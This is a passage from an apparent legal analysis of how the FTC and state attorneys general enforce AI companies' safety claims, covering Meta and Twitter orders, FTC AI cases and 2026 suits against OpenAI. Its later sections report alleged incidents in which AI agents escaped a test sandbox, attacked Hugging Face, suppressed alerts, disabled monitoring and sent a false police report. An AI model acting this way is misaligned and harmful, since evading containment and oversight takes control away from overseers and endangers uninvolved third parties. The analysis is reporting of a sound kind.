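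In the first, Meta argued that Judge Kelly had made the terms part of his own court order in 2020, so the FTC could not rewrite them alone. Kelly held in November 2023 that the privacy terms belonged to the agency's order and that he had no jurisdiction over its attempt to change them. An appeals court reversed him in May 2025. Randolph (2025), in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, wrote for the court that Kelly had treated the terms as part of his order in his 2020 opinion. The court did not decide whether the FTC could change the terms and sent that question back to Kelly.

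In its second case, Meta argues that the proceeding is unconstitutional because, among other things, the FTC cannot both bring a case and judge it, and the proceeding violates Meta's right to a jury. In March 2024 Judge Randolph Moss refused to halt the FTC while the case continued, calling Meta's claim of irreparable harm "exceedingly weak", as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The D.C. Circuit (2024) also refused, finding that none of Meta's five constitutional arguments was likely to succeed.

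But Moss did not dismiss the case, because the Supreme Court was about to decide *SEC v. Jarkesy*, which concerned the Securities and Exchange Commission's use of in-house judges. In June 2024 the Court held that the SEC must give defendants a jury trial when it seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. That ruling may help Meta less than it appears to, since the FTC is seeking to change Meta's future duties, not to collect penalties, in this proceeding. In August 2024 the FTC again asked Moss to dismiss the case, and he had not ruled when the FTC issued its decision in January 2025.

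In that decision, the FTC rejected Meta's argument that an agency cannot change a settlement without the other side's consent. The FTC Act lets the agency modify its orders when facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it, and the commissioners found that this power covers consent orders too. They also cited the agreement Facebook signed in 2011, which expressly allowed the FTC to modify the resulting order in the same way as any other.

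Andrew Ferguson, who was about to become chair, had sounded doubtful two months earlier. At a hearing he asked why the agency was rewriting an order Meta had allegedly broken when it could ask a federal court to hold the company in contempt, Insurance Journal reported. But in January he agreed that the FTC had authority to reopen the settlement, Swift (2025) reported in *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement*. Swift thought sanctions might still be years away.

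The dispute over the FTC's power to impose its new restrictions continued under the new administration. After the appeals court sent the first case back, Meta asked Kelly again for an injunction, arguing that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm (MediaPost, *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*). In April 2026, almost three years after the FTC had proposed the restrictions, the government asked the court to refuse. It argued that Meta had negotiated the 2020 settlement knowing that the law allowed the FTC to modify its own orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening of FTC proceedings*, 2026).

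Meta's success on appeal could also hurt the company. If the privacy terms are part of a court order, Kelly can enforce them directly, and the government could pursue the contempt case Ferguson had asked about.

### The shareholder suit against Facebook's directors

Facebook paid the $5 billion, and none of its directors had to contribute. A group of shareholders sued in Delaware, whose law governs Facebook's internal affairs, to make the directors contribute. Directors of a Delaware company breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly let the company break the law, even when breaking it is profitable.

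The shareholders alleged that Zuckerberg, former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and several directors had knowingly allowed Facebook to violate the 2012 order. They also claimed that the board had agreed to a larger FTC penalty to spare Zuckerberg from personal liability. They sued on the company's behalf, so any money they won would go to Meta. They wanted the defendants to repay more than $8 billion in penalties and other costs. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

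The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled on its second day, before Zuckerberg had testified. The defendants later agreed to a payment of $190 million to Meta, a small fraction of what the shareholders had claimed. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the directors had knowingly broken their duty.

Still, the case shows how a consent order can make directors more vulnerable. Facebook had to give every director a copy of the 2012 order, and a director who had received it would struggle to argue later that they did not know the company's duties. The shareholders still had to prove that each defendant knew Facebook was breaching those duties.

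### What the orders changed

The 2012 order made Facebook set up a formal privacy programme but apparently did little to change how it dealt with app developers. If the government's allegations are right, Facebook kept misleading people for years about the same kind of sharing. The assessor's approval may even have made matters worse by giving the company and the FTC false confidence.

There is better evidence that the 2019 order changed how Facebook worked. The company had to review products before release, give its board regular reports and let the assessor look for weaknesses. Meta's own figure of $5 billion in planned privacy spending measures effort rather than results. The assessor's findings are more informative. Earlier assessments had certified that the controls worked, while the one covering the six months to April 2021 identified specific problems that the FTC could use. This suggests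 the new design was better at detecting failures.

It was much less effective at getting them fixed quickly. The FTC didn't propose its changes until two years after that assessment period ended, and the resulting litigation has lasted even longer. Outsiders can't tell how many of the problems Meta has since corrected, because the details are largely confidential. Neither order set a general limit on how much information Facebook could collect, so Facebook could have complied perfectly and still kept most of the business Chopra criticised.

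Twitter's record is similar. It settled with the FTC in 2011 after hackers gained control of its systems, accepting a 20-year order that required outside security assessments every two years for the first decade. In 2022 the government alleged that Twitter had broken the order by using phone numbers and email addresses for targeted advertising after telling people it was collecting them for account security. More than 140 million users had provided them. Twitter paid $150 million and accepted a stricter order. Facebook had faced much the same accusation over phone numbers in 2019, and the assessments had not prevented the alleged conduct at either company.

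That second order was in force when Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and told staff to give outside journalists full access to its internal systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in 2024 that full access would probably have violated the order. She wrote that long-serving security employees gave the journalists more limited access instead.

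## What has the FTC done about AI companies' claims?

The Facebook and Twitter orders protected personal information. The FTC has applied the same ban on deception to companies that sell AI, but mostly in small cases about products that allegedly didn't work as advertised. It has moved more slowly with the largest developers. It has questioned them about data and children's safety and proposed a disputed policy on accuracy. In the summer of 2026, it opened an investigation amid reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

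### Cases about what a product can do

In 2024 and 2025 the FTC settled with four companies over claims about how well their AI products worked. None of them admitted wrongdoing.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DoNotPay** | Its "robot lawyer" could do the work of a human one | It never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a lawyer's | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers and a ban on unsupported claims to replace professionals |
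| **Evolv** | Its AI scanners would detect weapons at school entrances and ignore harmless items | The scanners missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that a student used in a stabbing, and stopped students over laptops and water bottles | A ban on unsupported claims, and a right for some schools to cancel their contracts |
| **IntelliVision** | Its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had learned from millions of faces | Error rates varied with sex and region of birth, and the training images showed only about 100,000 people | A ban on misrepresenting accuracy or bias, and a duty to test before making such claims |
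| **Workado** | Its detector spotted AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Independent tests found 53% accuracy on general text | A ban on unsupported accuracy claims, and a notice to customers |

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay lacked evidence for its claims, so the agency did not have to prove that the chatbot's legal documents were bad. According to the FTC, the company had neither tested the chatbot against human lawyers nor employed any lawyers to check the results.

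The difficulty in the IntelliVision case was that "bias" has several meanings. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, wrote separately that a company using such a word without defining it must be able to support every reasonable interpretation. Developers describe their models as "safe" and "aligned", which are at least as ambiguous. Under Ferguson's approach, that ambiguity could count against a developer that doesn't define them.

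Evolv's claims come closest to a safety pledge, because schools bought the scanners to protect students, who were not the customers. But protecting students was the product's whole purpose, whereas preventing a biological attack is hardly ever a reason to buy a chatbot.

The FTC continued to pursue these cases after the change of administration in 2025. It settled with Workado under Ferguson and has since challenged a company over claims that its conversational AI could replace customer service staff. BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) treats the latter case as traditional deception enforcement.

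### Why the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant with an option for generating customer reviews. A user could type a few words and receive a review full of details the user had never supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated very large numbers of reviews, and in 2024 it ordered Rytr to stop offering the feature.

Ferguson and another Republican commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury. He thought the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool.

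The agency later adopted his view. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Commission set aside the Rytr order that December, concluding that the original complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened innovation. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta sees this as a move away from theories that burden developers, while cases over deceptive AI claims continue.

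The Rytr reversal barely weakens the case for enforcing safety pledges. Rytr's alleged fault was selling a tool that others might abuse, whereas a developer that skips a test it promised has itself misled people. But unfairness law would be harder to use against a developer that released a dangerous model without promising anything about it.

### Questions about data and children

The FTC's first known inquiry into a leading AI developer became public in July 2023, when a 20-page demand for information from OpenAI leaked. The agency asked whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive privacy and security practices, and whether ChatGPT had harmed people by making false statements about them. It also asked how OpenAI assessed risks before releasing a new model, a subject of many safety pledges. The FTC is not known to have brought public charges as a result.

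In January 2024 FTC staff warned companies that provide AI models to other businesses to keep their promises about customers' data, whether made in advertising or in terms of service. A provider would break such a promise if, for example, it said it would not train its models on what customers submit and then did so. A company that obtained data unlawfully might have to delete the models it built with it. The warning was guidance rather than a rule, but it applied the GeoCities approach to model developers.

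In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and what they tell users and parents about the risks. It used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting any particular company of a violation. The FTC could still learn from the answers where a company's practice differs from its public statements.

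### The proposed policy on accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. Inside Privacy (2026) contrasts it with the agency's earlier work on AI, which largely concerned claims about what products could do. The proposed statement concerns the objectives a developer trains its model to meet.

The FTC argues that AI companies have marketed their systems, expressly or by implication, as tools that aim for the best output that technology and resources allow, so consumers expect the systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal may deceive consumers, whether its motive is profit, influence over public opinion or compliance with a state law. Another firm, Arnold & Porter (2026), quotes the example of a developer that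 trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" when answering factual questions. The developer might avoid liability by telling users the truth about the model's aims.

The theory targets deliberate steering, so a chatbot's ordinary mistake would not be enough. But PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that models give varying answers to the same question, and that the agency has no test to separate an accidental error from a deliberate one. Investigators would probably need training records or internal messages that showed what the developer wanted.

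The proposal is also part of a dispute over state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how the deception ban applies when states require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The agency singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, under which AI companies can be liable for discriminatory outcomes. In its announcement, the FTC argued that a developer might distort its model's answers to avoid that liability and so deceive consumers. It also argued that such a state law is "impliedly preempted", or overridden, where it conflicts with federal regulation.

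This argument has a weakness even on its own terms. If a developer can cure the deception by disclosing what it has done, it can usually obey both Colorado's law and federal law. A policy statement also only explains how an agency reads a statute and does not have the force of law.

Civil liberties groups want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In joint comments, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that it violates the First Amendment, exceeds the agency's authority under Section 5 and cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place. A single fact in a chatbot's answer can be right or wrong, but they dispute that a whole language model can be accurate, and compare judging its accuracy to judging that of a search engine's algorithm. Developers have to make choices about a model's behaviour after its initial training, so there is no neutral version that the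 FTC could tell them to return to.

Other critics focus on evidence and on the agency's history. The theory depends on what consumers expect from AI, and the International Center for Law & Economics has urged caution about inferring those expectations. Bilal Sayyed reads *Kraft* to mean that the agency may also need surveys to prove the implied claim. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that Congress cut back the FTC's powers after the agency tried in 1978 to limit television advertising of sugary food to children.

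In comments on the proposal, the State Attorneys General (2026) agreed with the FTC that consumers rely on what AI companies say publicly about their models and that companies may be legally accountable for it. Public Knowledge and its partners also accept that the FTC has ample authority over companies' marketing claims and "security representations". So even groups that want to stop the proposal accept that the agency has the power it would need to enforce a specific safety pledge.

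The proposal might also give developers a legal reason to publish their safety rules. Many developers train their models to refuse to give some accurate answers, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. If users expect the most accurate answer available, an undisclosed refusal policy could look like steering. However, if a developer published its rules, the FTC could compare them with the model's behaviour.

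Public comments closed on 31 July 2026. PYMNTS reported that the FTC had not finalised the statement or said when it would. No final version seems to have appeared by early November.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The investigation that the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It followed a series of incidents that the companies had disclosed. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and unexpectedly interacted with federal websites. OpenAI said the models had not compromised the government systems. Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia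 police.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to both companies. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on:

- security incidents
- safeguarding practices
- marketing materials
- privacy policies

An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI to gather information about potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The length of the demands and the list of documents come from one unnamed person who spoke to Curi. That person also said the FTC would later send demands to outside AI organisations.

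One of those organisations may be METR, the research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the investigation included METR. It is a nonprofit that may hold useful evidence, so it is probably more important as a witness than as a target. The FTC can demand documents from an organisation without accusing it of anything.

In the most recent known step, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed the demand and said people at other AI companies had received similar ones. The spokesperson did not name the executives or say whether any worked at OpenAI. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models'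 design. OpenAI said safety remained a priority and that it would work constructively with the agency.

By early November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company. It had not said publicly which statements or practices it suspected of breaking the law.

### Has the FTC enforced a pledge about catastrophic risk?

The FTC does not appear to have brought any case over a promise to prevent catastrophic harm. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, says the agency's earlier complaints against companies marketing AI tools were about deceptive claims for the use of AI. Each customer in the four settlements above could have compared the claim with the product, or paid someone to do so, but no customer can check whether a developer tested an unreleased model for its ability to help build a weapon.

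The documents sought in October could fill that gap. The agency could compare what a company told the public in its marketing materials and privacy policies with what its incident records and safeguarding documents show it did. It could check statements such as Anthropic's description of its two-party controls this way.

The White House accord would be less useful to the FTC in a case over the summer incidents. The companies signed it on 29 September, after the attack on Hugging Face, so its promise of controls to stop models hacking into other systems could not have misled anyone before then. The FTC would have to rely on older statements or new incidents.

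Ferguson's remarks suggest that the FTC is more likely to bring cases about harm than about pledges. On 25 September he rejected descriptions of AI agents as tools that "break loose" with desires of their own, and suggested that the developers who instruct them would be liable for any damage. He added that the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches might apply to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. This need not contradict his dissent in Rytr, because Rytr's customers decided what to do with its reviews, whereas the developers were running their own agents in many of the 2026 incidents.

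He would still have to connect the conduct to consumers. Hugging Face and the government agencies were not chatbot customers, although an attack on a platform can expose its users. The first case from the investigation therefore seems more likely to concern a security claim or a delayed disclosure than a company's threshold for intolerable risk.

### Presidential control of the agency

Congress gave the FTC some independence from the White House by allowing the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, leaving two Republicans. He alleged none of those grounds and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

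The two commissioners sued, and on 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The court held that the limits on removing FTC commissioners are unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

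The ruling leaves the deception test unchanged, and a company can still make the FTC prove its case. But the president can now remove commissioners who pursue a case he dislikes or who refuse to bring one he wants. He was influencing AI policy before the ruling. The White House had called for the review that preceded the Rytr reversal and ordered the statement on accuracy. Ferguson co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which in October told AI companies to report incidents immediately.

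This control could make enforcement of safety pledges more or less likely. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and he might want the FTC to act against a signatory that embarrassed him by ignoring it. But he has also resisted calls to slow AI development, and a long case against a leading American developer could conflict with that policy. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that support new regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law, according to Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'*.

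The agency could also choose its targets for political reasons. Anthropic told potential investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, Infobae reported. That is a company's warning about its own legal risk, and no public evidence shows that politics drove the subpoenas. Still, an open investigation puts pressure on a company even if the FTC never files a complaint, and the company might change its products or public positions to end the investigation.

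Outsiders may also find it harder to judge any settlement that follows. When the FTC settled with Facebook in 2019, Slaughter and Rohit Chopra published detailed dissents about what the agency had given up. Such dissents are less likely from a Commission made up only of the president's appointees from one party. Its orders may also be easier to undo, because a new president can replace the commissioners who approved them. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order about a year after making it final.

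## What can state attorneys general do with their own consumer laws?

The president's control over the FTC does not extend to the states. Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and in most of them voters elect the attorney general who enforces it. In 2026, state attorneys general moved faster than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI in June. Eight more states sued on 14 October, the same day the FTC demanded documents from the company, and Texas and California had also sued by 16 November.

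### How state laws differ from Section 5

Many state legislatures borrowed the wording of the FTC Act, so state and federal tests for deception often match. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the state supreme court's definition of a deceptive act, which covers anything likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Florida's statute also requires judges to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5 of the FTC Act. A developer that promised to test every model and then released an untested one would face much the same argument in Florida as from the FTC.

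Unlike the FTC, a state can often seek civil penalties for a first deceptive statement. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation without proving wilfulness.

Some states also ban more kinds of conduct than the FTC Act does. Florida forbids "unconscionable" practices, and its courts have kept an old definition of unfairness that includes "immoral" and "unethical" behaviour. In its 1980 letter, the FTC stopped treating immorality as a separate ground for finding a practice unfair.

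Nonprofit status may protect a company less under California's consumer law than under the FTC Act, because California defines the persons its law covers to include corporations and associations of every kind. California has sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company it controls. The foundation could still argue that its own activities were not business practices.

Private parties can use many of these laws too. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines a claim under California's consumer law with claims for negligence and a defective product. Starting a case is easier for an attorney general, because a private claimant must first establish standing.

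### The three prongs of California's law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Courts treat these as three separate grounds, so the state can win by proving any one of them.

Under the *unlawful* prong, a breach of almost any other law also violates the UCL. Lawyers call this borrowing. The other law supplies the rule, and the UCL adds its own penalties and court orders. The other law need not concern consumers. In the 1970s the state used the prong against a food company that had sold whale meat in breach of the penal code. For AI developers, an obvious law to borrow is SB 53, which bans misleading statements about whether a large developer follows its safety framework. But SB 53 has its own penalties, and a developer might argue that the legislature intended no others.

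The *unfair* prong covers conduct that breaks no other law. California's courts have not settled on one test for consumer cases. Some judges weigh the harm to victims against the usefulness of the practice. Others ask whether the practice goes against a policy the legislature has written into law, or apply the FTC's test. The choice could decide an AI case, because the FTC's test concerns injury to consumers, while the weighing test leaves more room to consider harm to bystanders, such as the owner of a website that an AI agent attacks.

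Under the *fraudulent* prong, the state must show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public. The prong does not require fraud in the ordinary legal sense, so the state need not prove intent, reliance or injury, just as under Section 5.

In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that judges cannot call a practice unfair under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) if another statute clearly permits it. In 2020 the same court held that a company facing civil penalties under the UCL has no right to a jury, so a judge would decide what the public understood an AI developer to have promised.

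### Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies

Texas used its consumer law against a claim about AI safety two years before the suits against OpenAI. At least four large Texas hospitals were using software from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, to summarise patients' records for doctors and nurses. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact.) The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure was probably wrong and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

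Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty. In September 2024 it signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a type of settlement that the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) allows. For five years, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor check the claim. It must also warn customers about harmful uses that it knows of or reasonably could know of. If Pieces breaks the assurance, a court will treat the breach as initial proof that it violated the DTPA.

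The settlement set no precedent, since no judge ruled on the claim. Still, it is a useful model for handling the numbers that developers publish in system cards. A rate of "severe" errors depends on who decides what is severe, and Texas addressed this by requiring the company to explain its measure. But the hospitals were buying the software, and its error rate was an obvious reason to choose it. A developer's promise about how it runs its own internal experiments has much less to do with any purchase.

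### What California says OpenAI promised

California's suit is about that kind of promise. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated, served a subpoena in September and sued in San Francisco on 16 November.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI repeatedly reassured its users and the public about how it handled models still in development. He contrasts those assurances with what he says the company did.

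| What OpenAI allegedly assured the public | What California alleges happened |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it |
| It monitored its models robustly | It did not follow its own policies on monitoring |
| It tested them in "sandboxes", isolated environments strong enough to hold them | The environment was flawed, and testing continued despite evidence that the safeguards were too weak |
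| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections that its public models have |

The first two allegations look strongest. "Constant oversight" is a factual claim, and OpenAI will struggle to support it after learning about a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim. OpenAI's own statements also help the state. After the attack, it admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, as Bonta points out in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

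The claim about sandboxes will depend more on its exact wording. "We test models in isolated environments" could be true even if the environment had a flaw nobody had found, but "Our models cannot get out" would be false.

The last allegation is the weakest of the four. Developers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it could do without them, and a test with the safeguards on might miss a dangerous ability. Switching them off would contradict a promise only if OpenAI had told people it kept them on, or had promised other protections in their place and failed to provide them.

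### The claim that OpenAI broke its own policies

California also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies. The accusation is at least partly about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety policy. The state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous, robust monitoring the framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report that cites the complaint.

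OpenAI published the framework, which matters because breaking a private staff manual deceives nobody outside the company, though it may be evidence of carelessness. The state will therefore want to rely on published text or on public statements that OpenAI follows its internal rules.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model that had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk without the extra safeguards required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported.

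OpenAI could also argue in California that its promise was ambiguous, but that defence is risky for a company that wrote the promise itself. Ferguson's reasoning about "bias" in the IntelliVision case would count the ambiguity against the company, and under the fraudulent prong of California's law, courts consider the likely effect on the public rather than what the company privately meant. The defence would work better against a claim that OpenAI knowingly lied, but California does not need to prove that it did.

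### The 80 other incidents

Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. If the figure is right, OpenAI will have a harder time presenting the July attack as a freak failure of an otherwise sound system, and any assurance it gave after the earlier incidents looks worse.

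The number of incidents does not measure their severity. A loss of control might mean that an agent opened one forbidden web page or that it broke into a hospital. California describes several grave examples in its complaint, including attacks on OpenAI's own systems and on foreign government databases that held health information. But the state admits it lacks details of all the incidents. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

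California's case also draws on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. These disclosures are proper evidence, but other developers may decide it is safer to publish less about their failures. Staying quiet carries a different risk, because a company that describes its safeguards but omits how often they failed may mislead people.

### Why California added public nuisance

A deception claim covers only what OpenAI said, so California also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance. California law defines a public nuisance as something that unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a town's air. For a nuisance claim, the state does not have to show that anyone heard a promise, and it can ask the court to order the danger removed.

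Nuisance law helps with the weakest part of the deception claim. Hugging Face had not bought a safety promise from OpenAI, and many website owners at risk from escaped agents have probably never read one, but their injury still counts under nuisance law. Bonta argues in the complaint that such people should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments".

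Courts disagree about what nuisance law covers. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products. The California ruling matters more here, and promoting a known danger is close to what Bonta alleges. But the lead paint was already on the walls of people's homes, whereas OpenAI can argue that the July attack is over and that a risk of future attacks is not yet a nuisance. The state would respond by pointing to the other 80 incidents.

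### How OpenAI has replied

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

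The point about other labs is weak against the deception claim. If no lab can reliably contain its agents, a company that told the public it could is in a worse position. The point is stronger against the unfairness and nuisance claims, where a court may ask what a reasonable developer would have done. OpenAI could say that it followed industry practice, and California would reply that OpenAI knew the practice was not good enough.

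The improvements since July may persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they can't make earlier statements true.

### The suits over ChatGPT

The other states' cases mainly concern a product that millions of people use. On 1 June, Florida's attorney general sued five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, including to parents of teenagers, while the chatbot gave users dangerous advice, encouraged some to kill themselves and helped others plan violence. He also alleges false answers, emotional dependence and weak age checks.

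Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and alleges that the company falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. These counts rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Another count borrows from COPPA, the federal law that protects the privacy of children under 13. Florida can borrow only from laws that themselves forbid unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, a narrower power than California's. The state also brings claims, such as negligence, that do not depend on marketing.

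Texas filed its suit in Collin County on 23 October under the DTPA and the SCOPE Act, a state law on children's use of online services. According to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable despite poor training and safeguards. It contrasts the company's commercial aims with its 2015 founding promise to benefit humanity without needing to make money. That promise is a poor basis for a deception claim because OpenAI made it seven years before ChatGPT existed and has since openly changed its structure.

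Texas appears to have copied part of its case against OpenAI from Florida's complaint, so the two suits do not represent two independent investigations. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Sued By Texas Attorney General Over Deceptive Practices* quotes a long passage from the Texas petition that blames OpenAI for mass shootings, suicides and addicted children. The passage matches one in Florida's complaint almost word for word.

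The eight states that sued on 14 October bring similar accusations. They say ChatGPT deceives adults with dangerous medical advice, feeds paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, the Associated Press reported. They also object that the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate. On that theory, the product's manner is the misleading representation, so the state doesn't need to point to an advertisement or a policy document.

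| | Florida | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filed** | 1 June 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| **Main statements at issue** | ChatGPT is reliable, adequately tested and safe for teenagers | ChatGPT is safe and reliable | OpenAI monitors and contains its experimental models |
| **Main harm alleged** | Suicide, violence, dependence and false answers | Much the same | Attacks on other organisations' computers |
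| **Main laws** | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, with COPPA borrowed | DTPA and SCOPE Act | UCL and public nuisance |

OpenAI said it had worked with experts to reduce ChatGPT's risks and wanted rules for "the entire AI industry - not just one company", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. The company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts, added parental controls and introduced tools that estimate whether a user is a minor. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, warned that the version for teenagers could give parents false confidence in its alerts. OpenAI disputed the group's methods and said some of the tests might have taken place before the controls were fully active.

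### Harm to users and promises about frontier development

The ChatGPT suits are closer to the ordinary work of consumer law. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe for teenagers may let a child use it, and the child may come to harm. The claim concerns the health and safety of the product's own users, so the state should have little trouble proving it material. The state will have more trouble with how general the marketing was and with OpenAI's warnings elsewhere that the chatbot makes mistakes.

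California faces roughly the opposite problem. The statements at issue there, about monitoring and containment, are specific enough to compare with records, but it is doubtful, as in an FTC case, whether customers care about them. Bonta can argue that customers care whether the company they pay and trust with their data can control its own systems. The allegation that agents gained administrator access inside OpenAI supports that argument because it connects a containment failure to a risk that customers share.

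Florida's complaint also makes accusations about frontier development, but mostly to show that OpenAI knew the dangers and put profit first. One accusation concerns a 2023 pledge to give a team working on the control of very advanced AI a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. Florida alleges that the team received only 1% to 2%, mostly on old chips. This promise would be unusually easy to check, though OpenAI could say that the deadline had not passed. It would then have to explain how it meant to keep the pledge after dissolving the team in 2024. Florida does not list the pledge among the deceptive statements in its main deception count.

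The other accusation is about GPT-4o, the model that several of the users in Florida's examples had talked to. The state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. Florida also says the Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, including by outside auditors. OpenAI could reply that the strictest rules did not apply because it had rated GPT-4o as medium risk. Florida's best answer would be that the rating came from the same hurried tests.

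If OpenAI led the public to think that it tested every model thoroughly, a parent could reasonably take that to include testing for risks to their child, even though a rushed test for catastrophic risk might reveal little about whether a chatbot is safe for a depressed teenager. Florida would still need more than its present evidence, much of which comes from press interviews with former staff, whereas California can rely on OpenAI's own reports and on what the company told investigators.

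### The defences OpenAI is likely to raise

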